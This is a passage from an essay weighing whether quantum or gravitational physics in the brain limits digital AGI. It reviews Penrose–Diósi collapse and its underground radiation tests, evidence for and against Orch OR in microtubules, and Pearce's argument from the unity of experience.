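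*E* = (*G*/2) ∬ δ*ρ*(**r**) δ*ρ*(**r**′) / |**r** − **r**′| d³*r* d³*r*′

where *G* is the gravitational constant. For a lump that simply moves from one place to another, imagine two identical copies of it in exactly the same position. *E* is the energy it would take to pull one copy away to the second position against the gravity between them, ignoring all other forces.

As an example, take a collapse after 25 milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) mention this time because it is the period of a 40-hertz brain rhythm that they associate with consciousness. The energy is

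*E* = (1.05 × 10<sup>−34</sup> joule-seconds) / (0.025 seconds) ≈ 4.2 × 10<sup>−33</sup> joules,

about a trillion times less than the typical heat energy of one molecule at body temperature.

The amount of matter this represents depends on how far the matter moves. For a solid ball in a superposition of two places that do not overlap, Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* gives a lifetime of about *ħ*/(20*Gρ*²*a*⁵), where *ρ* is the ball's density and *a* its radius. A 25-millisecond lifetime corresponds to a water droplet about 2.5 micrometres across, with a mass of about 8 trillionths of a gram. Because of the fifth power, the superposition of a droplet twice as wide would collapse in 1/32 of the time. The superposition of a single proton or neutron would last more than ten million years.

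When the two positions are closer together, collapse in the same time requires more matter. Hameroff and Penrose consider a crystal cube 10 micrometres wide, a few hundred times heavier than the droplet, in a superposition of two positions about the diameter of an atomic nucleus apart. They expect the superposition to last for seconds or perhaps minutes. At such short distances, the estimate depends heavily on how sharply the nuclei are located, since they contain nearly all the mass. Physicists also use definitions of *E* that differ by a factor of 8π, or about 25, so all these figures are rough.

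### Diósi's random dynamics

The lifetime formula doesn't describe what happens during a collapse or which alternative wins. The physicist Lajos Diósi, who had found the same lifetime before Penrose by a different route, did propose a full dynamics. He added a random component to the gravitational potential, with the same strength at every frequency, which physicists call white noise. Averaged over this noise, a quantum state *σ* changes according to

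d*σ*/d*t* = −(*i*/*ħ*)[*H*, *σ*] − (*G*/2*ħ*) ∬ [*m*(**x**), [*m*(**y**), *σ*]] / |**x** − **y**| d³*x* d³*y*

Here *H* represents the system's energy and *m*(**x**) the density of matter at point **x**, and [*A*, *B*] means *AB* − *BA*. The first term is the ordinary Schrödinger evolution. The second suppresses interference between different arrangements of matter at a rate that depends on *E*.

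People often call both proposals the Diósi-Penrose model, but only Diósi's dynamics has side effects that experimenters can look for without making a large superposition. Its noise constantly jostles every particle, so matter should slowly warm up and charged particles should give off faint radiation. Penrose's lifetime formula by itself predicts no radiation.

Both proposals have to treat particles as slightly spread out, because *E* would be infinite for point particles and every superposition would collapse instantly. The width of the spread is called *R*₀, and a smaller *R*₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. In Diósi's proposal, experiments determine its value. Penrose sets it equal to the quantum spread in the position of a nucleus, which is about 5 × 10<sup>−12</sup> metres in a cold germanium crystal. With Penrose's choice, Diósi's dynamics has no adjustable number, so it makes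 a definite prediction.

### The search for radiation

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (*Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, 2021) tested that prediction in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead cuts cosmic radiation by a factor of nearly a million. They surrounded a germanium detector with copper and lead and recorded gamma rays for about 62 days. At the energies they studied, the protons in a nucleus should radiate together, producing a much stronger signal than if each radiated alone.

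The detector recorded 576 events, while a simulation of the known radioactivity in the equipment predicted 506. Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and several members of the original team, see no compelling sign of collapse in the difference. The predicted signal is proportional to 1/*R*₀³ and would be about 140,000 extra events at Penrose's value of *R*₀. The team concluded with 95 percent probability that *R*₀ is greater than 5.4 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

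Two later searches used different detectors. In *A Search for Spontaneous Radiation from Wavefunction Collapse in the Majorana Demonstrator* (2022), Arnquist, Avignone and colleagues looked for X-rays in a large set of germanium detectors in the United States. Their corrected lower bound is 2.54 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres. Curceanu and colleagues convert this to about 8.7 × 10<sup>−11</sup> metres in Diósi's convention, which they use to compare all three experiments.

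The strongest bound comes from XENONnT, a dark matter detector at Gran Sasso that contains several tonnes of liquid xenon. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) accounted for the partial cancellation of radiation from electrons and nuclei at X-ray energies. They found no significant excess and put *R*₀ above 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> metres with 95 percent confidence. This lower limit is about 90 times Penrose's value for germanium.

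### What the experiments excluded

According to Curceanu and colleagues, the Gran Sasso result excluded Diósi's white-noise dynamics combined with Penrose's value of *R*₀. Some later summaries wrongly shortened this to "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". No experiment has tested the lifetime formula itself, because nobody has made a suitable superposition and watched it decay.

Diósi's dynamics also remains viable if *R*₀ is large enough, but a larger *R*₀ slows the collapse as well as reducing the unwanted radiation. Itzhaki argues that the values still allowed tend to make collapse too slow to explain why people never see large objects in two places at once. However, collapse is still fast enough for some allowed values. Aprile and colleagues cite a calculation in which objects about 10 micrometres across would collapse within a hundredth of a second for *R*₀ up to about 10<sup>−7</sup>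 metres.

Another way to reconcile the proposal with the experiments is to make the noise weaker at high frequencies, which would reduce the X-rays and gamma rays but could leave the collapse largely intact. Itzhaki derives noise of this kind from a speculative model in string theory. Curceanu and colleagues accept that such versions remain possible, but insist that anyone who proposes one must specify its noise and compare it with other experiments. This demand is fair, because proponents could otherwise explain away any negative result with an unspecified change to the noise.

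### From collapse to non-computability

If someone observed superpositions collapsing after the time *ħ*/*E*, it would be a major discovery about quantum mechanics, but it would not show that collapse does anything a computer cannot. In Diósi's dynamics the outcomes are random, so a digital computer with a source of random numbers could simulate them, and such a source does not let a computer calculate an uncomputable function. Simulating a large system might take an impractical amount of memory, but the dynamics would still be computable.

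Hameroff and Penrose acknowledge that in the current form of their proposal, the time of each collapse is also random. They add that in most situations the surroundings become entangled with the superposition and contribute uncontrollable randomness, which would hide any non-computable influence on the outcome. This explains why ordinary quantum experiments show only chance, but it also means they provide no evidence for the influence.

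Penrose expects the outcomes of collapse to be uncomputable because of the Gödel argument. The conflict between general relativity and quantum mechanics may be a reason to think that gravity causes collapse, but not that the outcomes are uncomputable. If the Gödel argument fails, the claim of uncomputability has no support. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Scott Aaronson agrees with Penrose that the mysteries of mind and of modern physics are related, but rejects his speculation about non-computable dynamics in quantum gravity.

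It is also unclear what kind of non-computable law Penrose needs. He writes in his 2012 foreword that a law letting the brain act as an oracle for the halting problem would not be enough, because a Gödel-type argument applies to machines with such an oracle too. He also considered a "cautious oracle", which can decline to answer, and found that the same reasoning applies to it. He wants the law to allow an unending ability to stand back from any given system and reflect on it, but he admits that it is hard to imagine how to build this into a physical theory.

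This difficulty is more serious than he allows. If the argument rules out every device that someone can specify exactly, it would seem also to rule out a brain that follows an exact new law of physics. New physics would then explain mathematical understanding no better than a computer program does.

### What physics still has to supply

To test the lifetime formula directly, experimenters would have to put a fairly heavy object in two places at once, protect it from decoherence, and check whether the superposition ends when the formula predicts. In 2003, Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a tiny mirror. Donadi and colleagues estimate that a superposition of a mirror weighing about a billionth of a gram would collapse in 2 to 13 milliseconds. Fuentes and Penrose (2018), in *Quantum state reduction via gravity, and possible tests using Bose-Einstein Condensates*, suggest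 using clouds of ultracold atoms instead.

Donadi and colleagues summarised the progress of such experiments up to 2021. Single atoms had been in two places half a metre apart, but they are far too light. Molecules of more than 25,000 atomic mass units had spread over hundreds of nanometres, but these are about 200 million times lighter than the water droplet in the example above. Vibrations in diamond had involved about 10<sup>16</sup> carbon atoms, which have enough mass, but the vibrations lasted only about a trillionth of a second. In 2012 Penrose hoped for results within several years, but Curceanu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that a direct test still awaits better laboratory techniques.

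A recent experiment supports one of the argument's premises. Penrose (2026), in *On the Curiously Retro-causal Effects of Quantum State Reduction in Quantum Reality*, cites a 2025 paper describing the experiment, which studied quantum systems in the Earth's gravity. It confirmed an effect that must exist if the equivalence principle, which treats gravity and acceleration as locally the same, holds for quantum systems. But the experiment concerned the Earth's gravitational field, and Penrose's proposal depends on the field of the superposed object itself.

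Penrose also needs a law for how the quantum state evolves. In the 2026 paper he accepts that the Gran Sasso experiment appears to have disproved the heating in Diósi's dynamics, and he proposes a picture of collapse without heating. If a superposition of two positions collapses to the left-hand one, the object's "classical reality" turns out to have been on the left ever since the two alternatives separated. Until the collapse, the other alternative existed only in a "quantum reality", which nobody can observe directly. Nothing in classical reality jumps, so nothing heats up, but the collapse seems to affect the past. Penrose gives no equation for this process.

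Others have proposed equations without random noise. Jusufi, Singleton and Lobo (2026), in *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy*, add a gravitational term to the Schrödinger equation and argue that their model escapes the Gran Sasso bound. Being deterministic does not make their equation uncomputable, and physicists routinely use computers to approximate solutions to equations of this general kind.

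Finally, someone would have to show from the law itself that its outcomes are uncomputable and not merely random, since no finite list of collapse results could settle this. The law would have to tie the outcomes to a particular uncomputable function, such as the one that solves the halting problem, reliably enough for a brain to use them. An artificial mind of this kind would need hardware that keeps a large enough superposition isolated until gravity collapses it, and a way to feed in questions and read out the answers.

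## The hypothesis of quantum states in the brain's microtubules

Penrose's theory requires a place in the brain where a large superposition can survive until gravity collapses it. In the mid-1990s he and Hameroff proposed microtubules as that place. Microtubules stiffen cells and serve as tracks for transport inside them. They called their combined theory orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR, because the cell's biology is supposed to orchestrate the collapses into useful computation.

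The argument from this theory to a limit on digital machines depends on five claims: that microtubules matter to anesthesia, that quantum effects occur in them, that these effects last long enough to influence neurons, that cognition uses them, and that no classical machine can match the result. Most of the experiments concern anesthesia or how tubulin interacts with light. Even clearly successful results from them would not settle the later claims.

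### How Orch OR is supposed to work

A microtubule is about 24 nanometres across. Its wall consists of 13 columns of the protein tubulin, whose basic unit, the dimer, is about 8 nanometres long. In the original theory, each dimer stores one quantum bit. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, by Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, describes the bit as a superposition of two shapes of the protein, coupled to an electron that spreads over a water-repelling pocket inside it. In later versions, the bit is a helical path of electric dipoles (pairs of separated positive and negative charges) that winds through many tubulins. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* objects that this change came after evidence against the first version. It is reasonable to revise a theory, but each new kind of bit needs its own estimate of how long its quantum state would last.

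The proposed cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Electrical activity at the neuron's membrane sets the states of the tubulins, for example by letting calcium into the cell.
2. Actin, another structural protein, forms a gel around the microtubules and isolates them while the tubulins enter a superposition.
3. The superposition spreads to neighbouring microtubules through the proteins that link them. Hameroff (2014) suggests that it also crosses into other neurons at gap junctions, which are direct channels between cells.
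4. Once enough tubulin has joined, the superposition collapses under Penrose's gravitational rule. The theory identifies this event with a moment of consciousness.
5. The gel turns liquid again, and the tubulin states left by the collapse influence whether the neuron fires.

The last step could work through synapses, which release their chemical signals somewhat unpredictably. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, suggests that microtubules adjust the probability of release.

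According to *Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026), about 20 billion of the brain's roughly 10<sup>19</sup> tubulins must be in one superposition for a collapse to occur every 25 milliseconds, in time with the 40-hertz brain rhythm.

### Microtubules and anesthesia

Anesthetic gases bind to many proteins, and most researchers think they cause unconsciousness by acting on ion channels, receptors and other targets together. Wiest argues that the main target is microtubules. The potency of these gases closely follows their solubility in olive oil, a pattern known as the Meyer-Overton correlation. Half a dose of one gas plus half a dose of another has the effect of a full dose, even when the two affect a given ion channel very differently. A single kind of target would explain both facts. But many brain proteins have oily pockets, so neither fact shows that the target is tubulin,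 the protein that microtubules are made of, and Wiest accepts that other targets contribute. For example, mice without working GABA receptors, which respond to the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, are somewhat resistant to the anesthetic isoflurane.

If anesthetics work partly by disturbing microtubules, a drug that stabilizes microtubules should delay their effect. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on eight male rats by Wiest's laboratory. The researchers injected the rats with epothilone B, a cancer drug that reaches the brain, and timed how long 4 percent isoflurane took to abolish the righting reflex, which makes a rat turn over when placed on its back. Those timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose the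 reflex after epothilone B. The average delay was 69 seconds, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 109 seconds. Without eight outlying measurements, the interval was 13 to 43 seconds.

The weak point is that each rat had all its sessions with epothilone B after all those without it, and rats become tolerant to isoflurane. In four other rats that never received epothilone B, the time to unconsciousness also rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions. Khan and colleagues argue that tolerance can explain only about 40 seconds of the delay in the main group, based on an estimated rise of 2.5 seconds a day over 16 days. But the confidence interval for the daily rise goes up to 14.5 seconds, which would give 232 seconds, so tolerance could account for the whole effect. A parallel group of rats on the same schedule, with dummy injections throughout, would have shown how much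 of the delay came from tolerance.

A later study in mice makes a real effect more likely. Ma and Wang report that the study broadly replicated the rat result with other drugs that act on microtubules. They still ask for larger, preregistered studies in independent laboratories.

Even a solid effect could have an ordinary explanation, because microtubules carry supplies to synapses and anesthetics can alter them through well-known chemistry. *Transient changes in white matter microstructure during general anesthesia* describes experiments in which anesthetics destabilized microtubules through an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to tau, a protein that helps hold them together. Wiest replies that isoflurane's known effects on synapses do not seem to involve microtubules. A sharper test would use animals whose tubulin has been altered so that isoflurane no longer binds to it. If tubulin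 is the main target, these animals should need much more of the gas to be anesthetized.

### The xenon experiment

Xenon is also an anesthetic, and its isotopes are chemically almost identical. Two of its stable isotopes have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus a tiny magnet, and the other seven have none. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice* (2018), Li and colleagues compared the two isotopes with spin and two without in 80 male mice, which breathed the xenon together with 0.5 percent isoflurane. The xenon concentration at which half of the mice lost the righting reflex was 15 percent for the isotopes without spin and 22 percent for those with spin.

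Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, find no conventional chemical explanation for the gap, but they still treat the experiment's reproducibility as an open question eight years later. They also point out that xenon and isoflurane may compete for the same site on the NMDA receptor, which most researchers regard as xenon's main target. Both isotopes with spin were lighter than both without it, so the design does not rule out mass as the explanation, though this is unlikely because xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1 percent.

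Proponents of Orch OR cite this result because ordinary chemistry gives nuclear spin no obvious role, but nothing in it points to microtubules. Wang and Ozturk propose that spin affects how easily xenon passes through chiral molecules, which differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. This would work at body temperature without long-lasting superposition. Another proposal involves pairs of electrons whose reactions depend on nearby magnetic nuclei, but Wang and Ozturk object that nobody has found such pairs at the sites where anesthetics act. The obvious next step is to repeat the experiment blinded in another laboratory, without isoflurane. If the difference between isotopes remains, Wang and Ozturk's suggested tests of how the isotopes dissolve in oil and bind to the NMDA receptor could help locate its cause.

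### Light and energy in tubulin

The best evidence for quantum effects in microtubules comes from tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs and emits ultraviolet light. Each tubulin dimer has eight tryptophans, and several of them can share the energy of one absorbed photon. Physicists call this packet of excitation energy an exciton.

In 2024 Babcock and colleagues measured quantum yield, the share of absorbed photons that a sample re-emits. Roeloffs and Tuszynski (2026), in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, give the figures as 12.4 percent for isolated tryptophan and 15.7 to 19.5 percent for microtubules. Babcock's team attributes the increase to superradiance, in which many molecules emit together, faster and more brightly than they would separately. Wiest and Puniani (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, call this decisive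 evidence of collective quantum effects at room temperature.

The fluorescence evidence is not decisive. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, is sympathetic to the quantum interpretation but lists the link between brighter fluorescence and superradiance as untested. He adds that two other recent reviews leave open a classical explanation. A tryptophan's brightness also depends on its immediate surroundings, which may change when tubulins join into a tube. Timing the emission would help, because superradiance should speed it up as more molecules take part. But cooperative emission does not by itself require quantum mechanics, since radio antennas can also emit cooperatively.

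Kalra and colleagues measured how far energy travels from excited tryptophans by attaching a dye that drains it and working out the distance from the change in fluorescence. Roeloffs and Tuszynski report a distance of 6.6 nanometres, more than the standard theory of energy hopping between molecules predicts. Adding the anesthetic etomidate or isoflurane shortened it significantly. This is a physical effect of anesthetics on tubulin, but even without them the energy travels less than the length of one dimer. An anesthetic molecule lodged near a tryptophan might simply obstruct the energy transfer. If the effect has to do with consciousness, it should grow with the dose and be larger for stronger anesthetics. According to Ma and Wang, only computer models have shown a match with anesthetic potency so far.

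Both experiments used ultraviolet light, which hardly reaches the inside of a skull. The relevant 280-nanometre photons each carry about 160 times the thermal energy scale at body temperature, so heat almost never excites tryptophan, though certain chemical reactions might. More importantly, an exciton is the wrong kind of superposition for Orch OR, because it rearranges electrons and moves hardly any mass, while gravitational collapse depends on mass being in two places.

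### Tegmark's estimate and the reply

The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known calculation of how long a superposition in a microtubule could last. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, considered a kink in the tube's electrical polarization, which an earlier classical model had described as travelling along the tube. Suppose that the kink is in two places at once. A nearby ion feels a slightly different force from each position, so its motion soon carries a record of where the kink is, and the superposition decoheres. The time this takes is roughly

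*τ* ≈ *a*³√(*mkT*) / (*Ngq*²*s*)

where *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* its mass, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. *N* is the number of elementary charges in the kink, *q* the size of one such charge, *g* the constant in Coulomb's law and *s* the distance between the kink's two positions. Tegmark used about 1,000 charges, a separation of at least the tube's 24-nanometre width, an ion about 26 nanometres away and a temperature of 310 kelvin. The result is about 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds. He considered this generous, because he left out collisions with water and about 1,000 other ions nearly as close.

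He also calculated that a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, with about a million sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside its membrane, would decohere in about 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds. Nobody in this dispute claims that neurons enter such superpositions.

In 2002 Hagan and colleagues replied that Tegmark had analysed superpositions of travelling kinks, a theory nobody held. Orch OR superposes two shapes of tubulin, which need to differ only by the width of an atomic nucleus. This makes the separation *s* about ten million times smaller. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's electric dipole, which disturbs distant ions less, and allowed for water's weakening of electric forces. With these changes, the formula gives a decoherence time of 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> seconds. If the actin gel keeps ions hundreds of nanometres away, they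 get 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> seconds, long enough for a 40-hertz rhythm.

They are right about the mismatch between Tegmark's model and the theory, but their own numbers are not reliable either. The formula assumes that decoherence is much faster than any other motion in the system, and they acknowledge that their longer decoherence times break this assumption. They also criticize Tegmark's formula for making superpositions shorter-lived in the cold, the opposite of what experiments show, but their version has the same defect. In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber disagree with both sides and conclude that decoherence rules out Orch OR but not every quantum account of the brain.

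The tiny separation also has a drawback, because atoms in a warm protein jiggle over distances thousands of times the width of a nucleus. If two shapes of tubulin differ by less than this, it is hard to see how a neuron could respond to one and not the other.

### Why more tubulin does not help

Since 2014, proponents have also considered much faster collapses. For a collapse after 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds, the superposition has to last only that long, but it must involve about 10<sup>15</sup> tubulins, or one ten-thousandth of those in the brain.

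This seems to make the theory easier to satisfy, but simple arithmetic suggests otherwise. If 20 billion tubulins collapse in 25 milliseconds, and the time is inversely proportional to their number, a single tubulin would take

0.025 seconds × 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> = 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds,

or about 16 years. Adding tubulins speeds up the gravitational collapse, but it speeds up decoherence by the same factor if each tubulin has its own surroundings, because a disturbance to any one of them reveals the state of all. So gravity acts first only if the surroundings would take more than 16 years to disturb one tubulin. Even the longest time that Hagan and colleagues propose is a tenth of a second.

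Some form of collective protection could change this. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the helical rows of tubulin might correct errors, as engineers hope to do in quantum computers, but nobody has observed this. They and Wiest also argue that living cells constantly supply energy, as a power source does to a laser, while Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium. However, the energy supplied to a laser keeps its light waves in step, which is different from preserving a superposition of two arrangements of matter.

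### Recent estimates

Newer calculations mostly concern electrons and dipoles, not whole protein shapes. In *On the Potential of Microtubules for Scalable Quantum Computation*, Mavromatos, Mershin and Nanopoulos (2025) treat the inside of the tube as a cavity in which ordered water interacts strongly with tubulin, and calculate a coherence time of about 10<sup>−6</sup> seconds. They do not adopt Orch OR's account of consciousness. They also argue that much shorter times can be useful, since light-harvesting proteins in some algae stay coherent for about 400 femtoseconds (4 × 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds) at room temperature. Other researchers now attribute some of these photosynthesis results partly to molecular vibrations.

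Gassab, Pusuluk and Craddock (2026), in *Quantum Information Flow in Microtubule Tryptophan Networks*, simulated excitons in tubulin. Coherence lasted about a nanosecond in states that radiate strongly and tens of nanoseconds in states that radiate weakly. Their equation includes losses from escaping light but not from jostling by water and ions, so the real times are probably shorter. When they modelled larger structures and added the irregular energies and positions found in real proteins, long-range transport broke down. This is a serious problem for a theory that needs coherence across billions of tubulins. *Molecular Dynamics-Derived Coloured Noise Mediates Anderson Localisation and Environment-Assisted Transport* (2026) also models how disorder traps tubulin's excitons. It includes a known effect in which moderate noise helps trapped energy move, but this does not keep distant tubulins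 in a shared superposition.

| What lasts, or has to last | Time |
|---|---|
| Electron motion in tubulin, according to Mapping Ignorance | 10<sup>−14</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>−11</sup> s |
| A superposed kink, according to Tegmark | 10<sup>−13</sup> s |
| Tryptophan excitons, according to Gassab and colleagues | 10<sup>−9</sup> to about 10<sup>−7</sup> s |
| Tubulin dipoles in a cavity, according to Mavromatos and colleagues | 10<sup>−6</sup> s |
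| Superposed tubulin shapes without gel, according to Hagan and colleagues | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> s |
| The firing of a neuron | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> s |
| One cycle of a 40-hertz rhythm | 2.5 × 10<sup>−2</sup> s |

Roeloffs and Tuszynski cite Kalra's experiments as showing quantum states that last up to 5 nanoseconds. But a molecule can stay excited much longer than it stays coherent with its neighbours, and a single tryptophan molecule in plain water stays excited for about 3 nanoseconds.

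Echternach argues that the necessary next step is to measure decoherence in microtubules directly. Very short laser pulses could do this for excitons. Mavromatos and colleagues propose looking for Rabi splitting, in which one line in a spectrum becomes two because light and matter exchange energy faster than it leaks away. Supporting Orch OR itself is harder because it requires evidence of interference between two shapes of the same protein in conditions like those in a cell.

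### From microtubules to thought

Even if coherence lasted long enough, Wiest and Puniani acknowledge that the theory would also need electrical activity at the membrane to set the quantum state, the state to influence the membrane in return, and a single state to extend over many neurons. Tegmark doubts that this is possible, because neurons decohere constantly and anything that communicates with them would decohere too. But a laboratory quantum computer also works in isolation and then delivers an ordinary answer, so his argument does not completely refute the theory. For microtubules to work this way, the actin gel would have to seal and release them in many neurons at nearly the same moment, perhaps 40 times a second.

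The faster collapses raise a different difficulty, because perception and brain rhythms are far slower. In *Consciousness in the universe*, Hameroff and Penrose suggest that microtubule vibrations with slightly different frequencies produce slow beats, as two nearly identical musical notes do. But two vibrations of about 10 million hertz produce a 40-hertz beat only if both stay regular for about 25 milliseconds. If quantum coherence ends after 10<sup>−7</sup> seconds, the beat has to be classical.

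The most relevant experiments come from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group, which reports that driving microtubules at their resonant frequencies changes the firing of cultured neurons. Ma and Wang consider this important support for the idea that microtubule vibrations have a function, but the findings still need independent confirmation. They also would not by themselves show that microtubules have quantum states, because resonance can be entirely classical, as in a bell.

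Wiest also cites brain scans in which Christian Kerskens and David Pérez found an unusual signal that varied with wakefulness and short-term memory. They interpret it as a sign of entanglement, in which separate parts share one quantum state. Another researcher has disputed this interpretation, though Wiest notes that the critic offered no classical explanation of the signal. Wiest's other evidence is that the mathematics of quantum probability fits some human judgments well, such as answers that depend on the order of the questions. Roeloffs and Tuszynski point out that the mathematics can fit these judgments without physical quantum processes in the brain.

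To test whether cognition uses quantum coherence, researchers would need to record the coherence in a living animal alongside behaviour and brain waves, and then disrupt it while leaving transport, synapses and the cell's skeleton intact. If thinking did not change, the coherence would be a by-product.

### What a classical machine could still do

Even if the brain contained working quantum bits, it could, like any ordinary quantum computer, compute only what a Turing machine can. Only Penrose's conjecture that the collapse of quantum states is uncomputable implies that the brain could do more, and none of the experiments on microtubules, anesthetics or xenon tests that conjecture.

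Quantum bits in the brain could still make digital simulation intractable. But if they gave people the kind of speed that quantum computers have, people should be good at tasks that suit quantum computers. The best-known is factoring large numbers, and people are very poor at it. Wiest thinks the advantage lies in memory instead. He notes that a standard model of associative memory with 100 simple neurons reliably stores only 15 or 20 patterns, while a quantum version could hold exponentially more. The smaller capacity may be a problem for that model of the brain, but a digital computer does not have to store memories that way and can use more chips.

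Microtubules might also add to the brain's computation without any new physics. Roeloffs and Tuszynski cite an estimate by the physicist Philip Kurian that protein fibres in a cell could perform about 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, compared with about 1,000 for a neuron's electrical signals. For 100 billion neurons, that would raise the total from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second. The higher figure is an estimate of what the fibres could physically do, and nobody has shown that neurons use any of this capacity. If they did, copying a brain in digital hardware would take far more computation, but a machine that reached general intelligence by another method would not need that extra computation.

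## Pearce's argument from the unity of experience

The philosopher David Pearce, in *Non-Materialist Physicalism*, also traces the mind to quantum states in the brain, but his theory does not depend on gravitational collapse or anything uncomputable. He argues that digital computers cannot have unified experiences. He accepts that they may surpass people at most intellectual work, so his argument limits AGI only if some of that work requires experience.

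### The binding problem

When someone watches a red ball roll across the floor, different groups of neurons respond to its colour, its shape and its motion. Yet the person sees one rolling red ball in a single scene. The phenomenal binding problem is to explain how activity in separate cells can amount to one experience.

The brain must also track which colour goes with which shape, but that is an information problem, which a digital vision system can solve by storing both features under the same label. Phenomenal binding concerns why there is a single experience of the ball, and storing the features together does not obviously explain that.

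Binding sometimes partly fails. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with akinetopsia cannot see motion. Pearce imagines a pride of lions approaching a grazing animal that has both disorders. The animal would see a single lion that kept appearing nearer without seeming to move. He concludes that binding is extremely useful and that natural selection favoured it.

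### From unity to quantum states

Pearce's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A person's experience at any moment is unified.
2. Everything about the mind follows from physics. No property can appear in a complex system that physics could not in principle derive from the system's parts.
3. Separate classical parts, such as neurons or bits, cannot add up to a unified experience, however many signals they exchange.
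4. A quantum superposition is one state and not a collection of parts. If the neurons for colour, shape and motion briefly share a superposition, that state could be the unified experience.
5. A digital computer works only because its bits stay separate and definite, so it has no unified mind, whatever program it runs.
6. Without a unified mind, it cannot investigate experience from the inside. It therefore lacks part of what Pearce calls "full-spectrum" intelligence.

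He defends the third step most plainly in an interview by Magnus Vinding (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*. He imagines replacing every 1 and 0 in a computer with a tiny "pixel" of experience and running the program as before. Pearce says the result would be a heap of separate pixels, and that faster or more complex code would not merge them. He means the pixels fairly literally, because he thinks the world's basic fields consist of experience. Physics describes how those fields behave but leaves open what they are in themselves.

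Many philosophers would reject the third step. On their view, an experience is unified because the ball's colour, shape and motion are all available together to memory, speech and action, and classical parts can make this happen. Vinding finds it very hard to believe that colliding billiard balls, or lighthouses signalling to each other across hundreds of kilometres, could have a unified mind. But billions of cells releasing chemicals onto each other would seem just as unlikely to have one to anyone who did not already know about brains. Vinding also reasonably asks why synchronized electromagnetic fields would not be enough. A field spreads continuously through the brain, so even classical physics contains more than separate pieces.

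The fourth step has a problem with its physics. A superposition combines alternative states of the same system, such as a neuron firing and that neuron not firing. If the neurons for colour, shape and motion all fire, that is a single definite state, and describing it requires no superposition. Several parts share one quantum state when they are entangled, but neurons also become entangled with their surroundings, such as water and ions. This is decoherence, which Pearce calls "unbinding". He would need to explain why entanglement between neurons creates a unified mind while entanglement with everything else destroys it.

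The fifth step is also less secure than it looks. Pearce assumes that quantum mechanics has no exceptions, so the parts of a computer chip must enter fleeting superpositions too. He regards these as noise unrelated to the program. The difference between brains and chips therefore depends on his claim that the brain's superpositions match what the person perceives.

### Trillions of frames a second

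Pearce accepts Tegmark's estimates of how fast superpositions in the brain decohere. Tegmark thought these estimates ruled out quantum theories of mind, but Pearce bases a prediction on them. He proposes that a mind is a rapid succession of superpositions, between about 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> a second. The succession seems continuous, as a film does at 24 frames a second.

A neuron takes around a millisecond to fire, so it could not respond to any single frame. This makes it hard to see how evolution could have favored frames that represent lions over frames that represent nonsense. Pearce appeals to "quantum Darwinism", the physicist Wojciech Zurek's account of how some states survive contact with their surroundings better than others. He suggests that brains have evolved so that useful superpositions resist decoherence slightly longer than useless ones. But how long a superposition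 lasts depends on things like how much charge it moves and how far. Nobody has shown that these factors would make a superposition representing a lion last longer than one representing a flying purple dragon, and Pearce concedes that the mechanism is unknown.

### The proposed experiment

Pearce deserves credit for saying what would prove him wrong. His experiment uses living neurons grown in a dish:

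1. Train the network to recognize several objects.
2. Use ordinary recordings to find which neurons fire together when it recognizes each one.
3. Use matter-wave interferometry to look for superpositions of neurons lasting less than a femtosecond (10<sup>−15</sup> seconds), and work out which neurons take part.

Pearce predicts a perfect match, with each superposition involving exactly the neurons that fire together for a given object. He would be wrong if the experiment found no interference, as might happen if superpositions collapse by themselves in the way Penrose proposes, or if it found interference involving irrelevant neurons. In his talk *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology* (May 2026), he told his audience to believe his claims about digital minds only if this experiment confirms them.

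Nobody can yet test neurons for this kind of interference. Matter-wave interferometry sends an object along more than one path at once and looks for interference where the paths meet. *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (2025) reports interference of sodium particles with more than 7,000 atoms and a mass above 170,000 atomic mass units. The body of a neuron is about a billion times heavier. Mass may not be the main obstacle, because these experiments isolate their particles from almost everything, while a working neuron has to sit in warm salty water. Pearce admits that experimenters cannot cool neurons to protect the interference, and he leaves the design of a suitable instrument to them.

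A perfect match would refute the standard view that such brief states are irrelevant to brain function. But it would not show that the superpositions are experiences, because a critic who rejects Pearce's view of matter could accept the result as a surprising new fact about neurons.

### Linking a brain to a quantum computer

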